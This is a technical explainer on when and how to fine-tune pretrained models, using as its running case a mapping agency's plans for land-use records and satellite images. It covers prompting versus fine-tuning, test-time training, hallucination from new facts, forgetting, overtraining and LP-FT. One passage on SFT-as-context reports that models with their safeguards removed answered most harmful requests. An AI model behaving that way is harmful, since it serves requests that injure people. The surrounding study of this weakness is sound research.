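Prompting's advantage also has limits. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts caused interference. Prompting was markedly less accurate when nonsense words replaced the celebrities' names. With the smaller model Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat prompting on some questions, including those that required drawing conclusions from premises. All these results come from one family of models.

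The training data contained the information that fine-tuning failed to use. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings, reversals and inferences from the training documents, then added them to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then generalised about as well as prompting on the celebrity dataset and in many cases better on the others. The agency could likewise have a model turn each report into several questions and answers before training on it. This requires extra computation once, whereas a long prompt requires it for every query.

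A smaller experiment tested a made-up procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Accuracy with the prompt barely changed as the number of examples grew, while accuracy with fine-tuning started lower but rose steadily. With eight examples, adding a correct description of each expression before its answer helped fine-tuning, but adding descriptions written by a language model did not.

### Training on a single puzzle

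The best evidence for updating weights on a handful of examples comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and one unstated rule turns each input grid into its output grid. The solver has to apply the rule to a new input and get every cell right. Prompting alone used to do badly on ARC. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) lists a score of 9.0% for GPT-4o, a much larger model than the paper's own.

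They used test-time training, which updates the weights for one test problem, answers it, and then discards the update. Three grid pairs are far too few to train on as they stand, so they multiplied them:

1. Hide the output of one pair and keep the other pairs as demonstrations. This gives a practice puzzle with a known answer. Three pairs give three practice puzzles, or six if the order of the two demonstrations also varies.
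2. Rotate or flip every grid in a practice puzzle in the same way. A square has eight orientations, so six practice puzzles become 48. Swapping colours consistently yields many more.
3. Train a small LoRA correction on up to 250 of these practice puzzles.
4. Solve the real puzzle with the original pairs in the prompt.

The transformations add usable data because they keep the link between input and output intact. For example, swapping red and blue changes the rule "fill every closed shape with red" to "fill every closed shape with blue", and the demonstrations show the new rule.

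On 80 puzzles, test-time training raised the accuracy of a model with one billion parameters from 5% to 29%. The improvement depended heavily on the format of the practice data. The model solved 55% fewer puzzles without the transformations, and 38% fewer when it trained on bare pairs instead of practice puzzles with demonstrations. Training one shared correction for all the puzzles reduced the number solved by 24%. Akyürek and colleagues had used the same 80 puzzles to choose the training settings, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

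A model with eight billion parameters improved from 18.3% to 47.1% on the full public evaluation set of 400 puzzles. Part of that gain came from a voting step in which the model solved several transformed versions of each puzzle and kept the most frequent answers. Combined with a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles, the method reached about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%, but it scored 47.5% on a set the organisers had kept from the public.

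Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned these pretrained models on synthetic puzzles of the same type before test-time training, so the few test-time steps only had to adapt models that could already read and write grids. This is a much smaller change than learning a new kind of task from three examples.

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) used a similar method but updated the model once for all puzzles. It turned the evaluation puzzles into about 12,000 practice puzzles and mixed in 10,000 others to stabilise training. When Akyürek and colleagues applied their procedure to that paper's model, the score rose from 39.3% to 53.0%. The organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), called test-time training a dominant approach among language-model entries and predicted that it would be the main way to improve such models on tasks outside their pretraining.

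Later work reduced the compute the method needs for each puzzle. In *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), 64 training steps on one puzzle took an average of 51 seconds on a consumer graphics card, after 98 hours of preparatory fine-tuning on a data-centre card. Changing the settings of the test-time step made little difference. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) extends the question to VARC and TRM, two specialised puzzle-solving systems. The organisers' prediction has been less accurate for general models, since OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 82.8% without an update for each puzzle.

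ARC puzzles suit the method unusually well because rotating them or swapping their colours easily produces new training data. Most tasks have no such transformations, so Akyürek and colleagues also tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning and language tasks. They used Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, ten examples per task and no preparatory fine-tuning. They could create more training data only by varying which example was hidden and the order of the rest.

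| Use of the ten examples | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9 |
| In the prompt | 50.5 |
| Training on the bare pairs | 51.5 |
| Training on practice prompts with one example hidden | 57.8 |

Training on the bare pairs hardly beat the prompt. Training the model to make better use of a prompt gained another 6 points, so prompting and training can work together. The standard errors averaged about 0.4 points over five random choices of examples. Twelve tasks improved by at least two points, and two got worse by at least that much. Matching brackets improved a lot, but evaluating logical expressions step by step fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

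### Facts the model could not state before

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether SFT can add facts. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S questions such as "Where is Benedict located?", repeating each one many times with ten different prompts. If the model never gave the right answer, they labeled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions without any reference material.

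The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When they stopped training at the best point on a development set, after five to ten epochs, the unknown examples had done almost no harm, since the model had fitted few of them. The harm came with longer training. A simple formula fitted the test accuracy (in percent) well, explaining 86% of its variation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (share of the dataset that is known and fitted) − 8.3 · (share that is unknown and fitted)

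With half the dataset unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has fitted only the known half and 36.4% when it has fitted everything. The measured drop between the best stopping point and 50 epochs was also about four points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. When the model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and its accuracy on facts it had reliably produced before fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

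Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In their main model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts outside the training data rose to 93% as the model learned the answer format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they trained the model on the known facts alone, accuracy stayed at 96%.

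One explanation is that training on unknown facts teaches a habit of answering without support. A competing explanation is that storing a new fact disturbs old facts with similar internal representations. To distinguish them, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places and their countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model could not have known either kind, so under the first explanation both should have taught the habit.

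With a million new facts, the realistic names cost 39 points on old facts and the identifiers at most 4. With 10,000 facts and four levels of resemblance to real city names, the loss rose with resemblance, from 2.1 through 3.8 and 7.2 to 10.3 points. In their account, one training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer y to an old question by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, k_new and k_old are the internal vectors for the new and old subjects, u_y and u_a are the output directions for the answer y and the new fact's answer, and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. If the two subjects' vectors are orthogonal, the update does not affect the old fact. Errors fall on the old facts whose subject vectors are closest to the new subject's, whereas in the linear network discussed earlier they fell on inputs whose features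 the update had missed.

Gekhman and colleagues found that training on one kind of fact, such as locations, also lowered accuracy on other kinds, such as who founded what. Similar names explain that drop less easily, and the test with invented places covered only one relation, so the cause remains uncertain. Another possible cause is that the new answers themselves become too likely. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, which resembles the fine-tuned Gemini model's preference for names from its training data.

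The damage was smaller with more ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, some of which contained facts. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only about 2.5 points below its level before training.

### What narrow training costs elsewhere

A fine-tuned model can lose general abilities as well as facts. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they were made from. Eight specialised in mathematics, eight in programming and three in estimating the nutrients in a meal from its description. Fine-tuning greatly improved the specialised skill but lowered scores for general abilities by 33.2 points on average. For example, Qwen3-8B recognised 99.6% of queries that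 had nothing to do with food. After fine-tuning on nutrition, it recognised 10.7% and invented nutritional values for most of the rest.

The average covers eleven scores and depends heavily on the two from the nutrition models. Those two fell by about 75 points each, while the other nine fell by 23.7 points on average, which is still large. Some of the scores also measure wording habits more than ability. For example, Tang and colleagues counted a reply to a non-food query as a failure if it contained phrases like "contributes about", and their multilingual mathematics score depends only on whether the word for "answer" is in the right language.

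In their remedy, SFT-as-context, the fine-tuned model answers the query first. The parent then receives the query, that answer and a fixed instruction to accept the answer unless it contains a definite error, and writes the final reply. This requires no further training and leaves the parent's weights unchanged.

| Ability tested | Parent | Fine-tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, % | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
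| Programming, % | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Nutrient estimates, average error (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Following instructions, mathematics models, % | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Questions within a conversation, programming models, % | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Replying in the user's language, nutrition models, % | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Recognising non-food queries, nutrition models, % | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

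The combination kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the lost general ability. The second pass alone does not explain this. The parent model's nutrient estimates stayed poor, with an error of 36.6, when it received its own first answer as context, and the fine-tuned model recognised only 17.9% of the non-food queries when it received its own.

The parent model's reliance on the answer is also a weakness. Tang and colleagues tested parent models alongside versions with the safeguards removed. The parents produced harmful responses to 17% of harmful requests, the altered versions to 71%, and the two combined to 62%. The agency would also have to run two models for every report.

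Most of this evidence concerns narrow datasets, which are not necessarily small. The nutrition models were trained on 40,000 meal descriptions for ten epochs. Two of the mathematics models, s1.1 and LIMO, are closer to the agency's situation because each was fine-tuned on only about a thousand worked solutions. On problems that also set a format for the reply, the model they were both fine-tuned from solved the problem and followed the format 31.9% of the time, compared with 17.6% for s1.1 and 22.9% for LIMO. Small datasets can therefore cause forgetting too, although how much depends on the training settings. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) tested a model fine-tuned on 1,024 examples, which kept between 33% and 97% of its earlier correct answers on other tasks, depending on the learning rate.

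### Format, skill and fact

Format is the easiest thing to teach with a small dataset. LIMA, a language model, became a competitive assistant after fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, which Gekhman and colleagues cite as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly teaches style. Kaplan and colleagues showed that a model can learn the format without the facts. When they updated only the attention layers, the model learned 1% of the new facts, answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly and scored 93.1% on held-out known facts. When they updated all the weights, the model learned 94.6% of the new facts but scored 78.0% on the held-out known facts.

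Fine-tuning can also make existing knowledge easier to retrieve, beyond teaching the answer format. Gekhman and colleagues trained one model on facts it had always answered correctly and another on facts it had answered correctly only sometimes. On test questions that had been answered correctly only sometimes before training, the first model scored 60.1% and the second 69.9%. The second model did almost as well as the first on questions that had always been answered correctly.

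The evidence on skills is mixed. The gains on ARC and BIG-Bench Hard show that a few examples can be enough if the model already has related abilities and the training data imitate how it will be used. There is little evidence that a few hundred examples can teach a skill when the model lacks related abilities. For the agency's land-use rules, the comparison to run is between only putting the examples in the prompt and also updating the model on practice prompts first.

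Teaching a model new facts is the worst use of a small fine-tuning set. The model learns them slowly, may be unable to infer "B is A" after training on "A is B", and can forget old facts. Kaplan and colleagues cut this forgetting from about 15 points to 2 with a penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to those of an earlier version, but the penalty does not make the new facts easier to use in new ways. The agency should keep the plot owners in a table and put the relevant rows in the prompt.

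The experiments on facts used about 6,000 to 16,000 or more training examples, and those on reversals used invented facts. None of these studies compared prompting with fine-tuning on a few hundred real documents that mix format, rules and facts, which is the choice the agency faces.

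## Choosing the pretrained model to start from

If the mapping agency decides to update a model's weights, the best model to start from may not be the one that scores highest before fine-tuning, which is usually the one with the most pretraining data. Strong features do help a frozen probe, as the comparison of MoCo backbones showed. But among the image models that Hwang and colleagues tested, two of the strongest became the weakest after fine-tuning on small datasets. Longer pretraining also leaves some language models worse after fine-tuning. In both cases the outcome depends heavily on the learning rate.

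### Fine-tuning on one shifted ImageNet and testing on seven

ImageNet-RIB, the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues posted in 2024 and revised in 2026, uses the eight shifted versions of ImageNet introduced earlier. They fine-tuned each model separately on each version for ten epochs and tested it on the other seven, so the mean robustness improvement (mRI) averages 56 changes in accuracy. In the main experiments they used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.001. All the models had already been trained on ImageNet itself, whatever their original pretraining data, so each had a working head.

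The table shows the results for four versions of ViT-B/16. The accuracies are averages over the eight datasets, in percent.

| Original pretraining data | Before | After full fine-tuning | mRI, full fine-tuning | mRI, linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, the usual ImageNet | 42.7 | 44.0 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million images | 57.8 | 52.3 | −5.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI's collection for CLIP, 400 million images | 60.6 | 22.6 | −38.0 | −2.0 |
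| LAION-2B, 2 billion images | 61.5 | 23.4 | −38.1 | −2.0 |

The LAION-2B model started almost 19 points ahead of the ImageNet-1K model and finished about 21 points behind it. Random variation between training runs cannot explain this reversal, since the standard error for full fine-tuning was at most 0.1 points over three random seeds.

The two models that collapsed were pretrained on images paired with text, while the other two were pretrained on images with category labels. To test whether the training method or the amount of data was responsible, Hwang and colleagues compared CLIP models pretrained on different amounts of data. They used ViT-B/32, which cuts images into larger patches, and gave each model a head built from text. With 100 million pretraining images, average accuracy fell from 38.6% to 31.3% after fine-tuning. With 400 million it fell from 42.6% to 18.8%, and with 2 billion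 from 48.7% to 15.7%, so fine-tuning reversed the ranking. Training on image–text pairs is therefore not enough to cause a collapse.

The same thing happened with Stanford Cars, a dataset of photographs of 196 car models that is unlike the rest of the benchmark. Fine-tuning on it reduced the accuracy of the CLIP model with 100 million pretraining images from 38.6% to 28.6% on the shifted ImageNet datasets, and that of the LAION-2B model from 48.7% to 4.8%. The LAION-2B model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also fell, from 66.6% to 6.8%.

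In contrast, earlier work by Ramanujan and colleagues (2023) found that more pretraining data made fine-tuned models more robust on the real-world shifts in WILDS. The size of the fine-tuning set might explain some of the disagreement with Hwang and colleagues.

### Dataset size and the damaged layers

Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B CLIP model on subsets of ImageNet's training images, with a small number of images per category. Fine-tuning on the smaller subsets lowered accuracy well below the pretrained model's, both on the shifted datasets and on ordinary ImageNet images. As the subsets grew, the CLIP models' accuracy on shifted images dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered, whereas the accuracy of ImageNet-trained models slowly declined.

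Kumar and colleagues' theory that a poor starting head causes the distortion does not explain the collapse. Every model in the main benchmark started with a head already suited to ImageNet's categories, and even LP-FT had an mRI of −37.1 with the LAION-2B model.

Hwang and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, the similarity score described earlier, to compare each layer's activations before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-R. The deeper layers changed most in all the models. In the LAION-2B and OpenAI models, the early layers also changed a lot, and one layer in the sixth of the network's twelve blocks stood out. Freezing that layer during fine-tuning worsened the mRI from −38.1 to −50.1, so the large change in that layer does not cause the collapse, or at least not alone.

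### Is it overfitting?

Hwang and colleagues conclude that overfitting is not the main cause, for three reasons. The LAION-2B and OpenAI models fitted the fine-tuning images more slowly than the ImageNet-21K model, yet lost their robustness within the first few epochs. Lower SGD learning rates, down to 0.00005, delayed the drop in robustness, but once the LAION-2B model had fitted the data, its mRI was still far below the ImageNet-21K model's −5.5. Finally, stopping at the epoch with the best accuracy on a held-out fifth of each fine-tuning set gave an mRI of −40.4, no better than before.

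These results rule out training for too long as the explanation, but not overfitting in the sense of failing on new examples from the same distribution. In another experiment, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet's validation images, which come from the same source as the images the models had just trained on. The LAION-2B model then classified 99.9% of those images correctly, but its accuracy on ImageNetV2, a close replica, fell from 75.6% to 59.4%. The ImageNet-1K model's accuracy on the replica rose slightly, from 66.4% to 66.9%.

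Both observations could be explained by the first updates wrecking the pretrained features, which would force the network to relearn the task from the few images it has. Fitting would be slow, robustness would vanish early, and a larger fine-tuning set would repair more of the damage. On this account, overfitting limits the recovery but does not start the collapse. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but the effect of the optimiser supports it.

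### The optimiser changes the answer

The standard recipe for fine-tuning CLIP models is AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate around 0.00001. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the benchmark with those settings, the LAION-2B model's mRI rose from −38.1 to −4.8, and the model still fitted 99.7% of the fine-tuning images. The OpenAI model's mRI was −5.7, and the supervised ImageNet models stayed within three points of zero. CLIP models that had not been trained on ImageNet and used a head built from text lost even less, between 0.9 and 2.6 points.

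The supervised models did not collapse in the main benchmark either, but two of them lost 30.5 and 49.2 points with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001. The CLIP models lost more and could not fit even the fine-tuning images.

Hwang and colleagues stress that the models keep the same order after the change of optimiser, since the LAION-2B and OpenAI models still lose the most. The order holds for the losses but not for the final accuracies. The LAION-2B model is still at about 57% after losing 4.8 points. The ImageNet-1K model started at 42.7%, so even a gain of three points would leave it more than ten points behind. Someone who fine-tunes gently should therefore still prefer the LAION-2B model. The smaller pretraining set is the better choice only when the learning rate is too high for the model pretrained on the larger set. That mistake is easy to make because settings that suit one backbone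 can ruin another.

### What the other fine-tuning methods saved

The benchmark also compares ways of limiting the damage in the main setup. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier training. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes to the model's outputs. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, and the "soup" averages the pretrained model with the models from full fine-tuning, EWC and LwF. The last column shows the ImageNet-1K model's accuracy on ImageNet-A after training on those same images. Its accuracy before fine-tuning was 15.0%.

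| Method | mRI, ImageNet-1K | mRI, ImageNet-21K | mRI, LAION-2B | ImageNet-A images fitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 | 97.5 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | 42.4 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | 18.7 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 | 97.2 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.5 | 54.3 |
| LwF | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.9 | 95.5 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 | 56.6 |
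| Soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 | 67.4 |

The soup did best for the models pretrained on ImageNet. For LAION-2B, the methods that leave the original weights alone did best. But LoRA had barely learned the new task (last column), so its small losses may reflect that more than any real protection. LoRA was also unreliable. On the LAION-2B model with a head built from text, its mRI was −52.5, worse than full fine-tuning at −37.4.

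WiSE-FT mixed the pretrained and fine-tuned models equally here. Hwang and colleagues found that the best mix for the LAION-2B model was 90% pretrained weights, which reduced the loss from 21.6 to 2.4 points. They chose that mix on the test data, so this estimate of the improvement is optimistic.

### Language models that pretrain for too long

Developers of language models have been pretraining them on more and more text, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). More tokens reliably improve the model before fine-tuning, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that a model pretrained on more tokens can perform worse after fine-tuning than one pretrained on fewer. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

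"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" compares six checkpoints, saved copies of the weights, from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Each checkpoint was fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions and replies, at seven learning rates. The comparison uses the rate that gave each checkpoint its best result on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of the fine-tuned checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens, although it had been the best on every test before fine-tuning.

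The effect is small and does not appear everywhere. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, the score on the new task kept rising with more pretraining, and only some of the older abilities got worse. They also saw no overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter model at up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had received about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so overtraining might still appear with more tokens, a question they leave open.

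*EvoLM* (2025) contrasts this with an earlier finding that heavily pretrained models scale reliably on later tasks. The two findings are compatible because the earlier work mostly evaluated models without further fine-tuning.

### Growing sensitivity to changes in the weights

Developers lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, so you cannot separate its effect from that of the number of tokens using a single series of checkpoints. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained small models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had seen, the more the noise damaged its predictions on ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had seen more tokens. Springer and colleagues call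 this progressive sensitivity. The gains from pretraining outweigh it only at first, so the error after fine-tuning falls and then rises as the number of pretraining tokens grows.

They also proved a version of this for a two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time, strongest first. A feature of strength σ is stored as a weight of √σ in each layer. Learning it lowers the pretraining loss by σ², but noise of variance γ² in every weight then passes through those two weights and adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the number of inputs. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the noise adds 0.5σ. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 and lets the noise add 0.5, so the feature is worth learning. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by only 0.09 and lets the noise add 0.15, so a network that stopped before learning it would withstand the noise better.

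In this model, if pretraining has not yet learned a feature, its weights are zero and fine-tuning cannot move them, so the feature still contributes σ² to the pretraining loss. If pretraining has learned the feature, fine-tuning shifts it to the strength τ that the new task requires, and its contribution becomes (τ − σ)², which is larger than σ² whenever τ is more than twice σ. For a weak feature with σ = 0.3 that the new task needs at strength 1, the contribution is 0.49 instead of 0.09. Extra pretraining therefore raises the pretraining loss after fine-tuning when it adds weak features that the new task changes a lot.

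*The Butterfly Effect* (2025), from a different group, reports related behaviour using another measure. Small disturbances early in fine-tuning can lead two copies of a network to quite different solutions. Longer pretraining made small image networks more stable against these disturbances, but it could make language models, including OLMo, less stable.

### How the learning rate governs overtraining

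Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to the learning rates used in fine-tuning and at the end of pretraining. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH at several constant rates. At equal training loss, runs with higher rates had lost more general ability, and their activations had moved further from the pretrained model's.

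The reason is that larger steps reduce the loss less for the same change in the activations. Rofin and colleagues measured the loss and the activations at points along each update, and found that the change in the activations grew in proportion to the step size while the reduction in loss grew more slowly. Suppose a step of size a changes the activations by a and lowers the loss by a − a²/4. Steps of size 1 then need four updates and a total change of 4 to lower the loss by 3. Steps of size 0.2 need about 16 updates, but a total change of only 3.2.

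The learning rate used in pretraining matters because it affects sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. For a loss of ½hw² with a single weight w and curvature h, a gradient step at learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so the steps diverge once h exceeds 2/η. Gradient descent therefore tends to keep sharpness near or below 2/η. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining raises this limit, so the model can settle in a sharper region, where a given change to the weights does more damage.

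Rofin and colleagues looked for this in five language models with public checkpoints, using the effect of random noise on the predictions as a proxy for sharpness. SmolLM3 and Apertus are informative because their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Both models' sharpness stayed flat until the rate dropped, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This suggests that lowering the learning rate causes much of the harm, though Rofin and colleagues note that the evidence is correlational.

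The number of tokens probably also matters. In the small models of Springer and colleagues, the learning rate always ended at zero, yet sensitivity rose with the token count. The effects of token count and low learning rates are hard to separate, since a longer run also spends more steps at low rates.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, intervened in pretraining itself. They approximate the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning as

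½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights and κ is the curvature in that direction. Halving the distance cuts the damage to a quarter, while halving the curvature cuts it to half. They continued the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens in two ways, once with the standard optimiser and once with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. The flatter model was slightly weaker before fine-tuning, at 42.9 against 43.2 on a set of benchmarks. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems to the same loss on the new task, it had forgotten 31% less. On a dataset of music, however, it had no advantage.

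The formula is only a rough guide. It usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning in experiments by Watts and colleagues, but Springer and colleagues found that large weight changes did more damage than the curvature predicted.

The harm from overtraining also depends on how the model is fine-tuned, not only on the checkpoint. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with a gradual change from the pretraining loss to the new one, and also with some pretraining text mixed in throughout. Both reduced the penalty for longer pretraining.

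All of this evidence comes from models of modest size, mostly 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the main fine-tuning sets contained well over 100,000 examples. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples usually takes fewer updates and moves the weights a shorter distance, which should reduce the damage, but these experiments do not show by how much.

### Comparing candidates on the agency's own data

The agency can't tell from pretraining scores or dataset size which model will be best after fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues also found that the distance between datasets predicted the loss of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images reasonably well, but did not consistently predict accuracy on the shifted ones. The agency is better off fine-tuning a few candidate models and comparing the results.

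1. Choose two or three candidates that differ in their pretraining, such as a large CLIP model, a network trained on ImageNet-21K and the satellite version of DINOv3. For a language model, an earlier checkpoint is a good candidate if the developer has published one, especially one from before the learning rate dropped.
2. Fit a linear probe to each, as a baseline.
3. Fine-tune each on the same 3,000 images for the same number of epochs, at the same three learning rates. Include a low one, around 0.00001 for AdamW.
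4. Compare each candidate's best run on the shifted validation set, here the images from Kenya and Ghana. Use the final accuracy, because the change from the starting point penalises models that started high.
5. Repeat the best two candidates with other random seeds, then test the winner once on Morocco.

Each candidate should get the same number of runs, but their final learning rates can differ. Comparing them all using SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 would have eliminated the LAION-2B model because of a poor choice of settings.

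Testing three candidates at three rates takes nine runs. At ten epochs each, that is 270,000 passes of an image through a network, less than a third of one epoch on ImageNet. The size of the validation set limits the comparison more than compute does. If the set has 200 images and a model classifies half of them correctly, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the agency cannot separate candidates that differ by two or three points, even by comparing them image by image. In that case it can pick the model that needs less compute to run, or the one that kept more of its other abilities.

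## Choosing which parameters to train, and in what order

After comparing candidates and choosing its starting weights, the agency still has to decide which of those weights to train. Useful options between training only the head and training everything include fitting the head before training the backbone, updating only a few layers, and limiting each layer to a low-rank change.

### Fitting the head first

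LP-FT begins with the linear probe, which the agency has already fitted as a baseline. The agency copies the probe's weights into the network's last layer, unfreezes the backbone and trains all the weights, usually at a lower learning rate than for full fine-tuning from a new head.

This order follows from the gradients of the two-layer network described earlier. The backbone's gradient contains the training errors r_i as a factor. A new head gets nearly every example wrong, so the backbone receives large updates that compensate for the untrained head. Fitting the head first reduces the errors, which makes the backbone's updates smaller.

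Proposition 3.7 by Kumar and colleagues covers the extreme case of perfect pretrained features. With LP-FT, the OOD loss then stays at zero throughout training, whereas with fine-tuning from a random head it is always above zero. The proposition applies only when each direction the features respond to lies partly inside and partly outside the span of the training inputs. Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper bound on the error of LP-FT for imperfect features, so the evidence for the method in that case comes from experiments.

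In 2022 experiments, LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy on in-distribution images, 0.6 points above full fine-tuning and 2.8 above probing. On shifted images it averaged 68.9%, 9.6 points above full fine-tuning and 2.7 above probing. The table shows where the gains on shifted images came from. The ImageNet row is calculated from the overall average.

| Shifted test data | LP-FT (%) | Lead over full fine-tuning | Lead over the probe |
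|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 93.5 | +1.2 | +10.8 |
| STL | 90.7 | +8.3 | +5.6 |
| Entity-30 | 62.3 | +1.6 | −0.9 |
| Living-17 | 82.6 | +4.8 | +0.4 |
| DomainNet | 80.7 | +25.2 | +1.0 |
| FMoW, Africa and Europe | 36.8 | +4.8 | +0.2 |
| Four ImageNet variants, average | 60.6 | +12.6 | +2.5 |

LP-FT beat full fine-tuning in every row. It beat the probe by a large margin only for the CIFAR-10 models, where the frozen features left the most room for improvement. On Living-17, DomainNet and FMoW, its lead over the probe was one point or less. So under a large shift, LP-FT mostly preserved the frozen features' robustness, and its advantage over the probe was better accuracy on images like those in the training set. On FMoW, that advantage was 2.7 points in North America and 0.2 in Africa and Europe.

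More recent evidence comes from federated learning, in which several institutions train one shared model without pooling their data and each then fine-tunes it on its own dataset. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), LP-FT consistently outperformed the standard methods for this local fine-tuning and distorted the features less. On DomainNet, stronger distortion was associated with larger losses on the institutions' combined data.

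### The size of the head

Kumar and colleagues attribute the success of LP-FT to the fitted head being close to the right one. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, add that the head's size matters as well. They use the neural tangent kernel, which treats a network's outputs as a linear function of small weight changes. After one epoch at learning rate η, the features and the category scores of an input x have changed by approximately

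- features: η Σ Θ(x, x_i) V₀ᵀ δ_i
- scores: η Σ [ (g(x_i)·g(x) + 1) I + V₀ Θ(x, x_i) V₀ᵀ ] δ_i

V₀ is the starting head, with one row of weights per category, and I is the identity matrix. δ_i is the difference between the correct label of training example i and the predicted probabilities. The kernel Θ(x, x_i) measures how much an update made for x_i also changes the features of x.

The head V₀ appears once in the formula for the features and twice in the backbone's part of the scores formula. If the head were ten times larger, a gradient step with the same learning rate would move the features ten times as far but change the scores through the backbone a hundred times as much. The backbone could then produce the same change in scores while moving the features a tenth as far.

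Probing tends to enlarge the head's weights because classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct category. Once the head classifies most training examples correctly, scaling up all its weights raises those probabilities further, so the weights keep growing until regularisation or the remaining errors stop them. Full fine-tuning can lower the loss by changing the features instead, and the head hardly grows.

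Tomihari and Sato measured this in RoBERTa, a language model to which they attached a new classification head. CB and RTE are tests of whether one text follows from another. CB has 225 training examples and RTE has 2,241.

| | Head size, CB | Feature change, CB | Accuracy, CB (%) | Head size, RTE | Feature change, RTE | Accuracy, RTE (%) |
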